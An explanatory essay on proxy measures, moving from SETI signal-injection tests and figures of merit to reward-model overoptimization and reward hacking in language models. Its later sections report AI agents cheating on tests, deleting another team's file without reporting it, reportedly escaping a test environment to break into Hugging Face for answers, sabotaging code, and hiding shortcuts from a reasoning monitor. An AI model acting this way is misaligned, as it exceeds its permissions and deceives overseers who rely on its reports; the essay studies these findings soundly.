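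SETI@home tested more of its pipeline. *SETI@home* (Anderson, Korpela and colleagues, 2025) describes how the project sorted 12 billion detections from 14 years of observations at Arecibo. Interference tends to reach a telescope wherever it points, so most of the filters looked for similar detections from different parts of the sky, over periods from milliseconds to 14 years. Another filter removed tones with almost no drift. Together these filters flagged about 17% of spikes, the short narrowband detections that made up the largest group. They also flagged about 11% of the spikes from birdies, which are simulated signals.

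A signal that survived the filters could still go unseen, because the software ranked about 20 million groups of detections and people had time to inspect only about 1,000. Anderson and colleagues therefore counted a birdie as found only if it ranked near the top. They generated 3,000 birdies with a range of strengths and widths, and gave half of them the changing frequency of a transmitter on an orbiting planet. For every width, the pipeline found at least 80% of the birdies above a certain strength. To reach that rate, a signal in the widest range had to be about 11,000 times as strong on arrival as one in the narrowest. The search reached its best sensitivity in only about 2% of the sky, because elsewhere the telescope usually moved on too quickly.

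All the birdies were continuous narrowband signals, but more than half of SETI@home's detections were pulses and repeating patterns. For those types, the team could only examine the highest-ranked candidates and judge, by what it calls subjective criteria, whether the software was working. It planned to observe 92 candidates again with FAST, and 70 of these were the continuous type it had optimised the search for.

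The team used earlier sets of birdies to develop the software. It adjusted filters that removed birdies without good reason, and it chose scoring formulas that ranked birdies highly. It also tried neural networks and other methods to find the best weights for the three parts of the score. These weights worked well for the birdies used in training but poorly for others, so the team went back to simple sums. Regressional Goodhart probably explains some of this, because when weights are chosen for their success with one set of birdies, part of that success is due to chance. Unlike Zhao and colleagues, the team finished the software before generating new birdies for the final test.

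*Berkeley Scientists set to home in on 100 signals* (Sanders, 2026) reports that the researchers also "blinded themselves" to the nature of the fake signals. This makes it harder for them to adjust a search, even unconsciously, to find the signals they planted. But a birdie counted as found based on its rank, so the test does not measure whether a person would have recognised it. Eric Korpela, the project's director, thinks researchers need to measure better what they exclude. On whether they are discarding real signals along with the interference, he said, "I do not think we know for most SETI searches."

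### Inspectors and the gorilla

People may also overlook a signal that reaches their screens. The psychologists Christopher Chabris and Daniel Simons asked people to watch a video and count the passes between players in white shirts. About half did not notice a person in a gorilla suit who appeared in the middle of the game.

*A cosmic gorilla effect could blind the detection of aliens* (2018) describes a version of this experiment by Gabriel de la Torre and Manuel García, neuropsychologists at the University of Cádiz. They asked 137 people to distinguish aerial photographs of artificial structures, such as roads and buildings, from photographs of natural features. One photograph contained a small figure of a gorilla. The results were similar to those of the original experiment. People who had seemed intuitive in an earlier questionnaire noticed the gorilla more often than those who had seemed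 methodical. De la Torre suggests that astronomers may likewise be missing signals in front of them, perhaps even from intelligences based on dark matter.

The experiment is good evidence that people who sort pictures by one feature can miss another, but much weaker evidence about why SETI has found nothing. The participants looked at photographs of landscapes, whereas SETI inspectors look at spectrograms that software has usually selected for narrowness, drift and position. Inattention could add to the losses from filtering, but it can't explain the loss of signals, such as wideband ones, that the software removed before anyone could see them.

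Seth Shostak, senior astronomer at the SETI Institute, replied that new ideas about how to search matter when they make predictions an instrument can check. He considers intelligent dark matter far-fetched, partly because dark matter does not give off the heat that complex life or machines would. The claim about inspectors is easier to check. Researchers could hide pulses, bursts and other unexpected shapes among real candidate plots, have experienced inspectors review the plots, and count how many of the hidden shapes they report.

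## How searches are scored against each other

No search has found a signal, so astronomers cannot rank searches by their results. Instead, they compare how thorough searches are using a single number called a *figure of merit*. This number is a proxy for a search's chance of success, and a mistake in it can make a weak search look strong. Astronomers also use null results to set limits on how common transmitters can be, and many of the same mistakes affect those limits.

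### The Drake figure of merit

Frank Drake, who carried out the first search in 1960, later proposed the best-known figure:

Drake figure = bandwidth × sky area ÷ (faintest detectable signal)^(3/2)

The power of 3/2 converts sensitivity into volume of space. A search that can detect signals four times fainter reaches twice as far, so it covers eight times the volume (4^(3/2) = 8).

Margot, Pinchuk and colleagues (2020), in *A Search for Technosignatures Around 31 Sun-like Stars*, calculated the figure for a UCLA search with the Green Bank Telescope. The search covered 0.309 GHz of usable bandwidth and about 11 millionths of the sky, and its faintest detectable signal was 10⁻²⁵ watts per square metre. Its Drake figure was therefore

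0.309 × 0.0000113 ÷ (10⁻²⁵)^(3/2) ≈ 1.1 × 10³²

The number means little until someone compares it with another search's. A search with twice the bandwidth would score twice as high.

Errors in sensitivity matter more than errors in bandwidth. If a team thinks it can detect signals ten times fainter than it really can, it will overstate its Drake figure by a factor of 10^(3/2), or about 32.

The figure gives an empty patch of sky as much weight as a patch full of stars. It also leaves out the range of drift rates searched and the share of signals the software loses. Paul Horowitz and Carl Sagan, whom Margot and colleagues quote, wrote in 1993 that the figure "probably does justice to none of the searches". They thought it measured the odds of success only if civilisations were spread evenly through space and sent weak signals at random frequencies.

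### Counting stars, and measuring the haystack

Breakthrough Listen wanted a figure that would suit its planned survey of a million stars. Enriquez, Siemion and colleagues (2017), in *1.1–1.9 GHz Observations of 692 Nearby Stars*, introduced the *continuous-waveform transmitter figure*, for which a lower score is better:

score = (transmitter power ÷ 10¹³ watts) × (1,000 ÷ number of stars) × (0.5 ÷ fractional bandwidth)

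The transmitter power is the power of the weakest transmitter the search could detect around its most distant star, assuming the transmitter radiates equally in all directions. The fractional bandwidth is the width of the band divided by its central frequency. For their own search, the three factors were 0.52, 1.45 and 1.14, which gives a score of 0.85. Project Phoenix, an earlier search, scored about 49.

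Unlike the Drake figure, this one does not improve when a survey covers more empty sky. But because it uses the distance to the most distant star, adding one remote star to a survey can make its score much worse even though the search has lost nothing. *Extending the Breakthrough Listen nearby star survey to other stellar objects* (Wlodarczyk-Sroka, Garrett and Siemion, 2020) reports an example. Price and colleagues' survey included the star HIP 1692, which they took to be 75 light-years away. It is actually about 2,450 light-years away, 15 times the survey's supposed limit of 163. Counting this star, as the rule strictly requires, would make the survey's score over 200 times worse.

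Enriquez and colleagues acknowledged that their figure omits the range of drift rates, partly because many earlier papers had not reported it. The figure also omits the efficiency of the software and the part of the radio spectrum searched.

A third measure, the *haystack fraction*, comes from a 2018 article by Jason Wright and two co-authors. It treats a signal's possible properties, such as its direction, frequency and strength, as the dimensions of a haystack, and measures the share of the haystack's volume that astronomers have searched. If only frequency and direction mattered, a search of a tenth of the frequencies over a tenth of the sky would have a haystack fraction of 1%.

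In *Strategies for Maximizing Detection Rate in Radio SETI*, Houston, Siemion and Croft (2021) object that this treats every part of the haystack as equally likely to contain a signal. If half of all transmitters used the tenth of the frequencies that astronomers had searched, the search would have had a 5% chance of covering any given transmitter, not 1%. They would weight the haystack by the density of stars and by the chance of detecting a transmitter. This would be an improvement, but weighting properties such as frequency would require guessing what senders prefer.

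### Ten thousand injected tones

The most serious omission has been the performance of the software. For example, Breakthrough Listen averages 51 consecutive spectra, which weakens fast-drifting tones. Margot and colleagues calculated that at 4 hertz per second, the fastest rate that Price and colleagues searched, only about 4% of a tone's power stays in each channel. Across all the drift rates in that search, they estimated an average of 16.5%, which would make its Drake figure about 15 times too high. They called this a rough estimate that might come down. Their own searches had an efficiency of 64%, so they judged their Drake figures to be too high as well, by a factor of about two.

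UCLA's current pipeline recovered 94% of the 10,000 tones injected to test it. Margot reports that the rate was 98.7% outside the frequencies with dense interference. In an earlier trial, his team found that most of the missed tones crossed a stronger signal, and the software kept only the stronger of the two.

The team then repeated the test with the spectra averaged in groups of 51, to imitate what Margot calls a widely used pipeline. Recovery fell to 5.7% for drift rates of up to 8.88 hertz per second in either direction, 12.7% for rates up to 4 hertz per second, and 25.3% for rates up to 2. Price and colleagues did not look for tones drifting faster than 4 hertz per second, so 12.7% is a fairer estimate for their survey than 5.7%, and 25.3% is fairer for the survey by Enriquez and colleagues.

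Multiplying each of the three percentages by its maximum drift rate gives about 0.51. This is what we would expect if the simulated pipeline found nearly all the tones that drifted more slowly than about half a hertz per second and almost none of the faster ones.

### A modified Drake figure

Margot and his team now use a modified Drake figure that also accounts for pipeline efficiency and the range of drift rates. Including both is sensible because, with the range alone, a team could improve its score by trying faster drift rates on averaged data, even though it would find almost nothing extra. Multiplying by efficiency would cancel this gain, because efficiency would fall as fast as the range grew.

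Margot writes that UCLA's own survey compares favourably on the modified figure with searches that had more telescope time. His pipeline is strong on the two added factors, but leaving them out favoured surveys with large losses. Enriquez and colleagues had also introduced a figure on which their own survey scored best of those they compared.

A better objection is that the modified figure may give too much credit for fast drift rates. Choza, Bautista and colleagues (2023), in *Technosignature Search of 97 Nearby Galaxies*, cite estimates of the drift rates that planets' motions would cause. To include 99% of known exoplanets, a search at 1.1 GHz would need to cover drift rates up to about 50 hertz per second. But astronomers find some kinds of planet more easily than others, and in a simulation that corrected for this, 0.55 hertz per second was enough. If the simulation is right, few planets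 would cause drift rates in most of UCLA's range, and averaging the spectra loses far fewer real signals than the 5.7% figure suggests.

### Breakthrough Listen's corrections

Choza and colleagues, of the Breakthrough Listen team, ran injection tests of their own and confirmed that their software loses sensitivity to drifting tones. They describe several possible remedies, such as merging neighbouring channels or correcting the raw data for drift before averaging, and say they are working on the software. They also give two Drake figures for their survey of galaxies, which differ by a factor of 117. The figure is 1.71 × 10³² for tones that drift no faster than 0.16 hertz per second, and 1.46 × 10³⁰ for the fastest-drifting tones they searched for.

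Their software nevertheless recovered every tone they injected in the drift test. This does not contradict Margot's result, because Choza and colleagues made the tones 1,000 times as strong as the noise to measure the loss. A tone that strong can lose 96% of its power and still be 40 times as strong as the noise. A recovery rate therefore depends on how strong the testers make their signals, and so does any figure of merit that includes a recovery rate.

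The tests also revealed a mistake unrelated to drift. The telescope's electronics divide the spectrum into broad blocks and are less sensitive near their edges. The software included these edges when it measured how much the noise varied, so it overestimated the noise. A tone that it rated at ten times the noise was about 33 times the noise. Choza and colleagues say the mistake affects both their search and past searches with the same software, and they used the corrected threshold to calculate their limits.

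With the correction, a signal must be 3.3 times as strong to be detected, which would reduce an uncorrected Drake figure about sixfold. The transmitter score for Price and colleagues' survey would rise from 0.11 to about 0.36. Neither number includes the additional loss from drift.

### What a null result rules out

To set an upper limit on how common transmitters are, suppose that a fraction *f* of stars have a transmitter strong enough to detect. The pipeline finds a share η of detectable signals, and each transmitter points at Earth for a share *D* of the time. Each star then has a chance *f* × η × *D* of producing a detection, and the chance that *n* stars all produce nothing is

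(1 − *f* × η × *D*)^*n*

The 95% limit is the value of *f* that makes this chance 5%. If *f* were any higher, a null result would be less likely than that. Margot gives the solution:

limit = (1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)) ÷ (η × *D*)

If the pipeline is perfect, the transmitter is always on, and the search covers more than about 20 stars, the limit is close to 3 ÷ *n*. The table shows the limit for 1,000 stars.

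| Pipeline efficiency | Limit if transmitters always point at Earth | Limit if they do so a tenth of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 0.32% of stars | 3.2% |
| 25.3% | 1.2% | 12% |
| 12.7% | 2.4% | 24% |
| 5.7% | 5.2% | 52% |

The same null result can therefore mean that at most one star in 300 has such a transmitter, or at most one in 19. If the transmitters point at Earth less than about 0.3% of the time, even the 94%-efficient pipeline rules out nothing, because the formula gives a limit above 100%.

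Some published limits are too strict even before correcting for efficiency. Wlodarczyk-Sroka and colleagues conclude that fewer than 0.066% of the star systems within 163 light-years have a transmitter of at least 10¹³ watts. They had 1,513 stars in that range, and 0.066% is one divided by 1,513. The 95% confidence limit for a perfect pipeline would be three times as high, at 0.2%. With an efficiency of 12.7%, it would be about 1.6%.

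Margot's own limit includes his measured efficiency. He finds that fewer than 0.0063% of stars within 20,000 light-years have an always-on transmitter of more than 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, over 2,000 times the power of the Arecibo radar. But he points out that clumps of gas between the stars make radio signals twinkle. Away from the plane of the Galaxy, a tone that would just reach the detection threshold has only about a 30% chance of being bright enough during the observation. It would have to be ten times stronger to have a 90% chance of being detected. The 94% in his formula does not include this loss, so his limit may also be too strict for tones close to the threshold.

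### A better score from old data

A radio telescope pointed at one star also receives signals from every other star in its beam. In one Breakthrough Listen field, Wlodarczyk-Sroka and colleagues counted 45 stars besides the target. Using distances from the Gaia space telescope, they did the same for all the fields that Enriquez, Price and their colleagues had observed, which raised the number of stars searched from 1,327 to 288,315. For each star they calculated the weakest transmitter the search could have detected, allowing for the star's distance and the telescope's lower sensitivity towards the edge of the beam.

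The recount was legitimate because the old count had left out stars that the telescope had observed. A tone from a background star would have appeared when the telescope pointed at the target and disappeared when it pointed several beam widths away, just as a tone from the target would. Enriquez and colleagues had assumed one star per pointing and said they would look at the background stars later.

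The transmitter score improved from 0.11 to 0.04. Including the other stars explains little of this improvement, although Garrett and Siemion (2022) attribute the improvement to it in *Constraints on extragalactic transmitters via Breakthrough Listen observations of background sources*. The recount grouped stars by how powerful a transmitter would have to be for the search to detect it, and each group includes the ones above it in this table. All the figures are for the Green Bank Telescope.

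| Stars counted | Number of stars | Transmitter power (watts) | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price and colleagues' targets | 1,213 | 2.1 × 10¹² | 0.11 |
| Recount | 145 | 10¹¹ | 0.045 |
| Recount | 1,180 | 10¹² | 0.055 |
| Recount | 1,491 | 10¹³ | 0.44 |
| Recount | 3,736 | 10¹⁴ | 1.7 |
| Recount | 149,518 | 10¹⁶ | 4.4 |
| Recount | 249,990 | 10¹⁸ | 260 |

A group of 145 stars has the best score, and the score for all 249,990 is more than 2,000 times worse than the original. Price and colleagues scored every target using the power needed at the far edge of their survey. Sorting the stars by power meant that those needing less were no longer scored using that value. In the group of 1,180, the power is less than half the old value, which is enough to halve the score. At most 238 of those stars can be new, because the recount added no more than 238 within 163 light-years. The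 original targets alone would therefore have scored about 0.07 or better.

The extra stars are mostly very distant, typically over 8,000 light-years away. They let astronomers set better limits on extremely powerful transmitters than the original survey of nearby stars could. Wlodarczyk-Sroka and colleagues advise caution about results for stars more than about 650 light-years away, because interstellar gas can widen a tone or make it flicker. The recount uses the same search results, so the software's faults affect it too. Margot and colleagues include the recount among the published claims that "almost certainly need revision".

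Garrett and Siemion looked for other galaxies in 469 of the same fields and found 143,024 catalogued objects beyond the Milky Way. They assumed that each galaxy they used for their limits contains about 100 billion stars. Including so many stars does not guarantee a good score, because the power a transmitter needs to be detected rises with the square of its distance. The search of 97 galaxies by Choza and colleagues scored between 2,828 and 3,793, depending on the frequency band.

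Margot's 2026 claim to have searched more than 70,000 stars is of the same kind. His team pointed the telescope at 151 targets and counted the 70,857 known stars in the beam, a method it adopted after 2021, following Wlodarczyk-Sroka and colleagues. The total is legitimate for the same reason. But the formula for the upper limit treats the stars as independent trials, and stars in the same beam are not fully independent. If interference blocks a frequency during one observation, the search will miss a tone at that frequency from any of the hundreds of stars in view.

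### Do teams design searches to raise their scores?

Scores matter to the people who publish them. Wlodarczyk-Sroka and colleagues mention a record transmitter score in the summary of their article, and UCLA and Breakthrough Listen have each introduced a figure that suits their survey. Teams may also plan their observations with the score in mind, though none of these articles shows that anyone has done so.

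The limited evidence in these papers suggests that the surveys came before the figures used to score them. Breakthrough Listen had already planned its million-star survey when Enriquez and colleagues devised a figure to describe it. The averaging that inflated its Drake figures was meant to save storage space, and Margot and colleagues describe the overestimate as inadvertent. The recount came after the observations, so it could not have influenced them.

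Some scores would be easy to raise for the wrong reasons. UCLA reports how many hits its software finds per hour of observing and per unit of bandwidth, and in 2020 its rate was about 200 times that of Price and colleagues. Much of the difference came from UCLA's good decision to keep weaker signals close to a strong one, which Breakthrough Listen's software discards. When Margot and colleagues applied a similar discard rule to their own UCLA data, about 10.1 million detections fell to 1.05 million. But practically all hits are interference, so a team could also raise its rate by observing from a noisier place. Danny Price suggested to Margot and colleagues that some of their hits might be false copies of strong interference, created because the team records its data coarsely, and they planned to check this.

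Houston and colleagues recommend designing searches around a score, the expected number of detections per year. They assume that one star in a million has a civilisation sending narrowband beacons, each of which takes 30 days to sweep the sky. A system that can observe 100 stars at once would need about 411 years to expect one detection, while one that can observe 10,000 would need about four. They therefore favour arrays of many small antennas, which cover more of the sky at once, and frequencies below 1 GHz, where each antenna's field of view is wider.

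This score is closer than the Drake figure to what searchers want. The guess of one in a million does not affect which instrument scores best, but the assumptions about the signals can. Gajjar and Brown's later model of stellar winds puts low frequencies at a disadvantage, because a tone at 300 MHz widens about six times as much as one at 1,400 MHz as it passes the same star.

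## Proxy objectives in machine learning

In machine learning, the score has to be set before training starts, whereas astronomers usually calculate a figure of merit after a search is over. This is because training repeatedly changes a system to raise its proxy objective, a number that a computer can calculate and that stands in for what the designers want.

In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners and rewarded it for points, which players earn by hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to circle in a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing, and it outscored the average human player without finishing the race.

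OpenAI used *reinforcement learning*, in which a system attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the system's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This method selects for high scores far more strongly than the company that hired people by test score, which could only choose among its applicants. Reinforcement learning favours the best attempts, generates a new batch that resembles them, and selects again, often many thousands of times. The process is guided only by the score, and can therefore arrive at behaviour that the starting system would almost never have produced.

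### A proxy learned from people's choices

Because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, developers of language models ask people to pick the better of two answers, many times over, then train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict those choices. The reward model can score any answer, so developers can use its score as the proxy objective for the language model. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

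Developers would have to keep asking people for new comparisons to find out when the reward model stops matching their judgement, which is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and treated its scores as the target. The gold model judged 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these judgements to train the proxies, which were smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

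Gao and colleagues then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers had really improved. Like astronomers who inject artificial signals, they could measure the failures because they had defined the ground truth themselves.

They applied pressure through reinforcement learning and through *best-of-n sampling*, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. Best-of-*n* leaves the language model unchanged but still selects on the proxy, and a larger *n* means more pressure.

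### Gold reward rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues measured how far optimisation had moved the system from its starting point with a quantity called the *KL divergence*:

KL = average of ln(new probability of an answer ÷ old probability)

The average is over the answers that the optimised system gives. If it always gives an answer that the starting model gave one time in 1,000, the KL divergence is ln(1,000), or about 6.9. For best-of-n sampling, the formula is

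KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1) ÷ *n*

which gives about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers and only about 10 for the best of 60,000. Gao and colleagues used the square root of this quantity as their distance, *d*, and found that the gold reward followed two curves:

- best-of-n: gold reward = *d* × (α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: gold reward = *d* × (α − β ln *d*)

The starting model's average reward is set to zero. α reflects how much optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly the benefit wears off. On the best-of-n curve, the gold reward peaks at *d* = α ÷ 2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. On the other curve, it returns to zero at about 2.7 times its peak distance.

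The next table shows the best-of-n curve for α = 1 and β = 0.2, values chosen only to show its shape. It uses an assumed proxy reward of 1.2 × *d* because Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores eventually rose roughly linearly with *d*. They could not find a formula that fit those scores well.

| Answers to choose from | Distance *d* | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
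| 147 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 1.25 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| 24 million | 4 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| 200 billion | 5 | 6.0 | 0 |

The proxy reward rises all the way down the table, but the answers do not keep improving. The answer with the highest proxy reward out of 22,000 is no better than the one chosen the same way from 147, and the one chosen from 200 billion is no better than an answer picked at random.

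There is good evidence for the best-of-n curve. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Random error in the proxy cannot easily explain the fall. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold reward would rise more slowly than the proxy but would never drop. Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal Goodhart, in which a relationship learned over one range fails outside it. For example, if longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, the model will keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. They had seen this in other experiments, where optimised models wrote very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

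Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further before the gold reward fell. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance.

Developers often subtract a KL divergence penalty from the reward to keep the system close to its starting point. In this experiment, the penalty only made training stop earlier. At a given distance from the starting point, the system was no better than one trained without a penalty, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

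Their set-up also leaves out the gap between what people choose and what they want. In an earlier OpenAI experiment, people rewarded a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball, and it learned to place itself so that it only appeared to hold it. A gold model cannot reveal this kind of failure because its choices are the target by definition.

### What has changed since 2022

The language models in that experiment were from the GPT-3 generation, and Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for systems that can manipulate a proxy. Researchers have since extended the curves to other training methods and explained more of their shape.

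Some newer methods train the language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. Using GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold model, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve fits these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Overoptimization therefore occurs even without a separate reward model, presumably because a limited set of comparisons is still a proxy for what people want.

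Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but could not say by how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an answer from a simple model in which the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve. With *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*, the greatest possible improvement is roughly proportional to

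√(the smaller of ln *M* and *K*)

More optimisation stops helping once *K* reaches about ln *M*, and more data stops helping once ln *M* reaches *K*. Because of the logarithm, the returns to data diminish steeply. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln *M*) by only about 40%, and doubling the data justifies raising *K* by only about 0.7.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the highest gold reward reached during optimisation depends on the amount of data, *M*. They used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, √(ln *M*) accounted for 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in *M*. Plain ln *M* accounted for 99.0%, too close to distinguish the two logarithmic formulas. The advantage of the square root was clearer for the larger proxies when the labels contained no noise. The formula has yet to be tested by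 Aouad and colleagues with human preferences or by training the language model itself.

The formula describes a ceiling that levels off, but Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall. In the theory, an ideal proxy scores each answer at its expected true reward given the data. Optimising such a proxy too far would bring no further gain, but no harm on average. The fall must therefore come from proxies that make imperfect use of their data. Training the proxy better could in principle prevent the fall, but raising the ceiling requires more data.

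### When a proxy is hackable

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy *unhackable* if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. A developer could optimize such a proxy to any degree without harming the target, but the paper proves that almost no proxy meets this condition.

| Answer | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
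| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 9 |
| C | 10 | 10 |

The proxy ranks the three answers correctly, but a system can also choose among them at random. One that gives A half the time and C half the time averages 5 on both measures. If training changes it to always give B, the proxy reward rises to 9 and the true reward falls to 1.

The proof assumes that the system may use any mixture of behaviours, and it relies on the expected reward of a mixture being a weighted average. An unhackable proxy must then rank every mixture exactly as the true reward does, except in trivial cases where one of the two rewards is the same for everything the system could do. Other unhackable proxies exist if the system must always pick a single answer, like the one in the table, or if it can choose only from a finite list of mixtures.

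The theorem shows that a harmful change exists, but training may never make it. In the example, a system trained until it maximises the proxy will always give C, which is also the best answer. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. The proxy must first correlate with the true reward for some reference system, such as the one that training starts from. It then counts as hackable only if the system that maximises it has a lower true reward than the reference system. If the reference system gives each answer a third of the time, maximising the proxy raises the true reward from about 3.7 to 10, so the proxy isn't hackable in this sense.

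### Rare answers with enormous scores

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether a KL penalty can protect the target depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors. Errors are *light-tailed* if their probability falls at least exponentially with their size, as under a bell curve, and *heavy-tailed* if it falls more slowly.

Suppose the answers that the reward model overrates most make up one in a billion of the starting model's answers. Training raises their share to 1% and leaves the relative frequencies of the other answers unchanged. This adds only about 0.15 to the KL divergence, so the penalty barely increases, and the system is no more useful than before. If the reward model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, these answers are overrated by about 6 points, and the average proxy reward rises by about 0.06.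 But if the chance of an error larger than *x* is 1 ÷ *x*², they are overrated by more than 31,000 points, and the average rises by over 300.

Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors in the proxy reward are heavy-tailed, some systems earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while being no better than the starting model. If the errors are light-tailed, relaxing the penalty for departing from the starting model lets the optimal system become arbitrarily good. The second result assumes that the errors are independent of an answer's true value and that there is no limit to how good an answer can be.

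The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured seemed to have light-tailed errors, which is reassuring about the catastrophic case. It also makes it less likely that a few enormous errors caused the fall that Gao and colleagues observed. A more likely explanation is that the errors were not independent, because reward models get worse at judging answers as the answers become less like their training data. However, the two groups studied different reward models, and Kwa and colleagues expect that future sources of reward may well have heavy-tailed errors.

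### Reward hacking in current models

Developers now also train models as agents that carry out long tasks, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. The agent can often pass the tests in a way the designers did not intend. Several laboratories and outside evaluators now measure how often this happens.

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that includes a test of reward hacking. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that each agent faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary that it should respect. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in shared file storage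 deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

The rates below come from Gray Swan and a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
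| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Rates of reward hacking vary so widely that it can't be an unavoidable result of training capable agents. But a low rate reflects only the kinds of cheating that Gray Swan's scenarios allow and its graders recognise, much as an injection test measures recall only for the injected signals.

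Models cheat more often when the task has no honest solution. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's own tests, reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and on 20% when the instructions discouraged cheating. For the older Claude Opus 4.6, the rate fell from 45% to 37.5% with the discouraging instructions. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer, Mythos Preview's rate fell from 13.3% to 3.8% with such instructions, but Opus 4.6's rose from 24% to 31.6%. Telling a model not to cheat is therefore an unreliable remedy, though it worked much better on the newer model.

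Agents have also cheated by leaving the test environment. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from theirs and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

Reward hacking can affect behaviour that has nothing to do with the original reward. Hubinger (2025) and co-authors at Anthropic and Redwood Research taught a model about ways to cheat, then trained it in coding environments that Anthropic uses for its real models. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage, including in the code for the study itself. Further safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Because the researchers had taught the model about ways to cheat, the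 experiment shows what can follow from reward hacking but is weak evidence of how often it does.

### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act. Developers can read this text, or have another model read it, and treat an open mention of a shortcut as a sign of cheating. *CoT Monitoring*, an earlier study by OpenAI, found that a monitor that read the reasoning detected reward hacking far better than one that saw only the model's actions and outputs. It worked even when the monitor was a weaker model than the one it was checking.

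In October 2026, Google reported what happened to this criterion in a small training run that put pressure on the reasoning itself. In this run, a penalty for taking shortcuts applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could then reduce the penalty in two ways, by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

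| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The solutions suggest that the model hacked more under the penalty, although a count of hacking terms alone would have made the penalty look very effective. If a monitor caught exactly the hacks that the reasoning mentioned, its recall would have fallen from 88.8% to 63.6%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, as the features associated with them did, the number of hacks that the reasoning did not mention roughly quadrupled.

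Google also reported a comparable run that calculated the penalty without the reasoning, and in that run the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that the drop was caused by the pressure on the reasoning and not by further training alone. Google did not use the first run to train any model it released, and other models may react less strongly. Cheng notes that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning.

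Before training, the reasoning was a useful proxy for what the model was doing. The penalty rewarded changes to the reasoning even if the behaviour stayed the same. The damage depends on the amount of optimisation. In OpenAI's study, a small amount of training against the monitor produced more capable and better-behaved agents, but with more training they learned to hide their intentions while continuing to cheat. The gold reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments similarly rose and then fell.

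Developers can keep a model's reasoning useful for detecting cheating by not penalising the reasoning itself, but they still have to penalise the cheating they catch. Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that, with any imperfect monitor, training will favour a violation whenever it earns more than the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which part of training makes a trait such as silent cheating more common.

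## Benchmarks as detectors of machine intelligence

After training a model on one proxy, developers usually test it with another. A benchmark is a detection criterion for ability because its scoring rule determines which answers count as evidence of that ability. The rule can produce a false alarm, by crediting a model with an ability it lacks, or a miss, by failing a model that has the ability.

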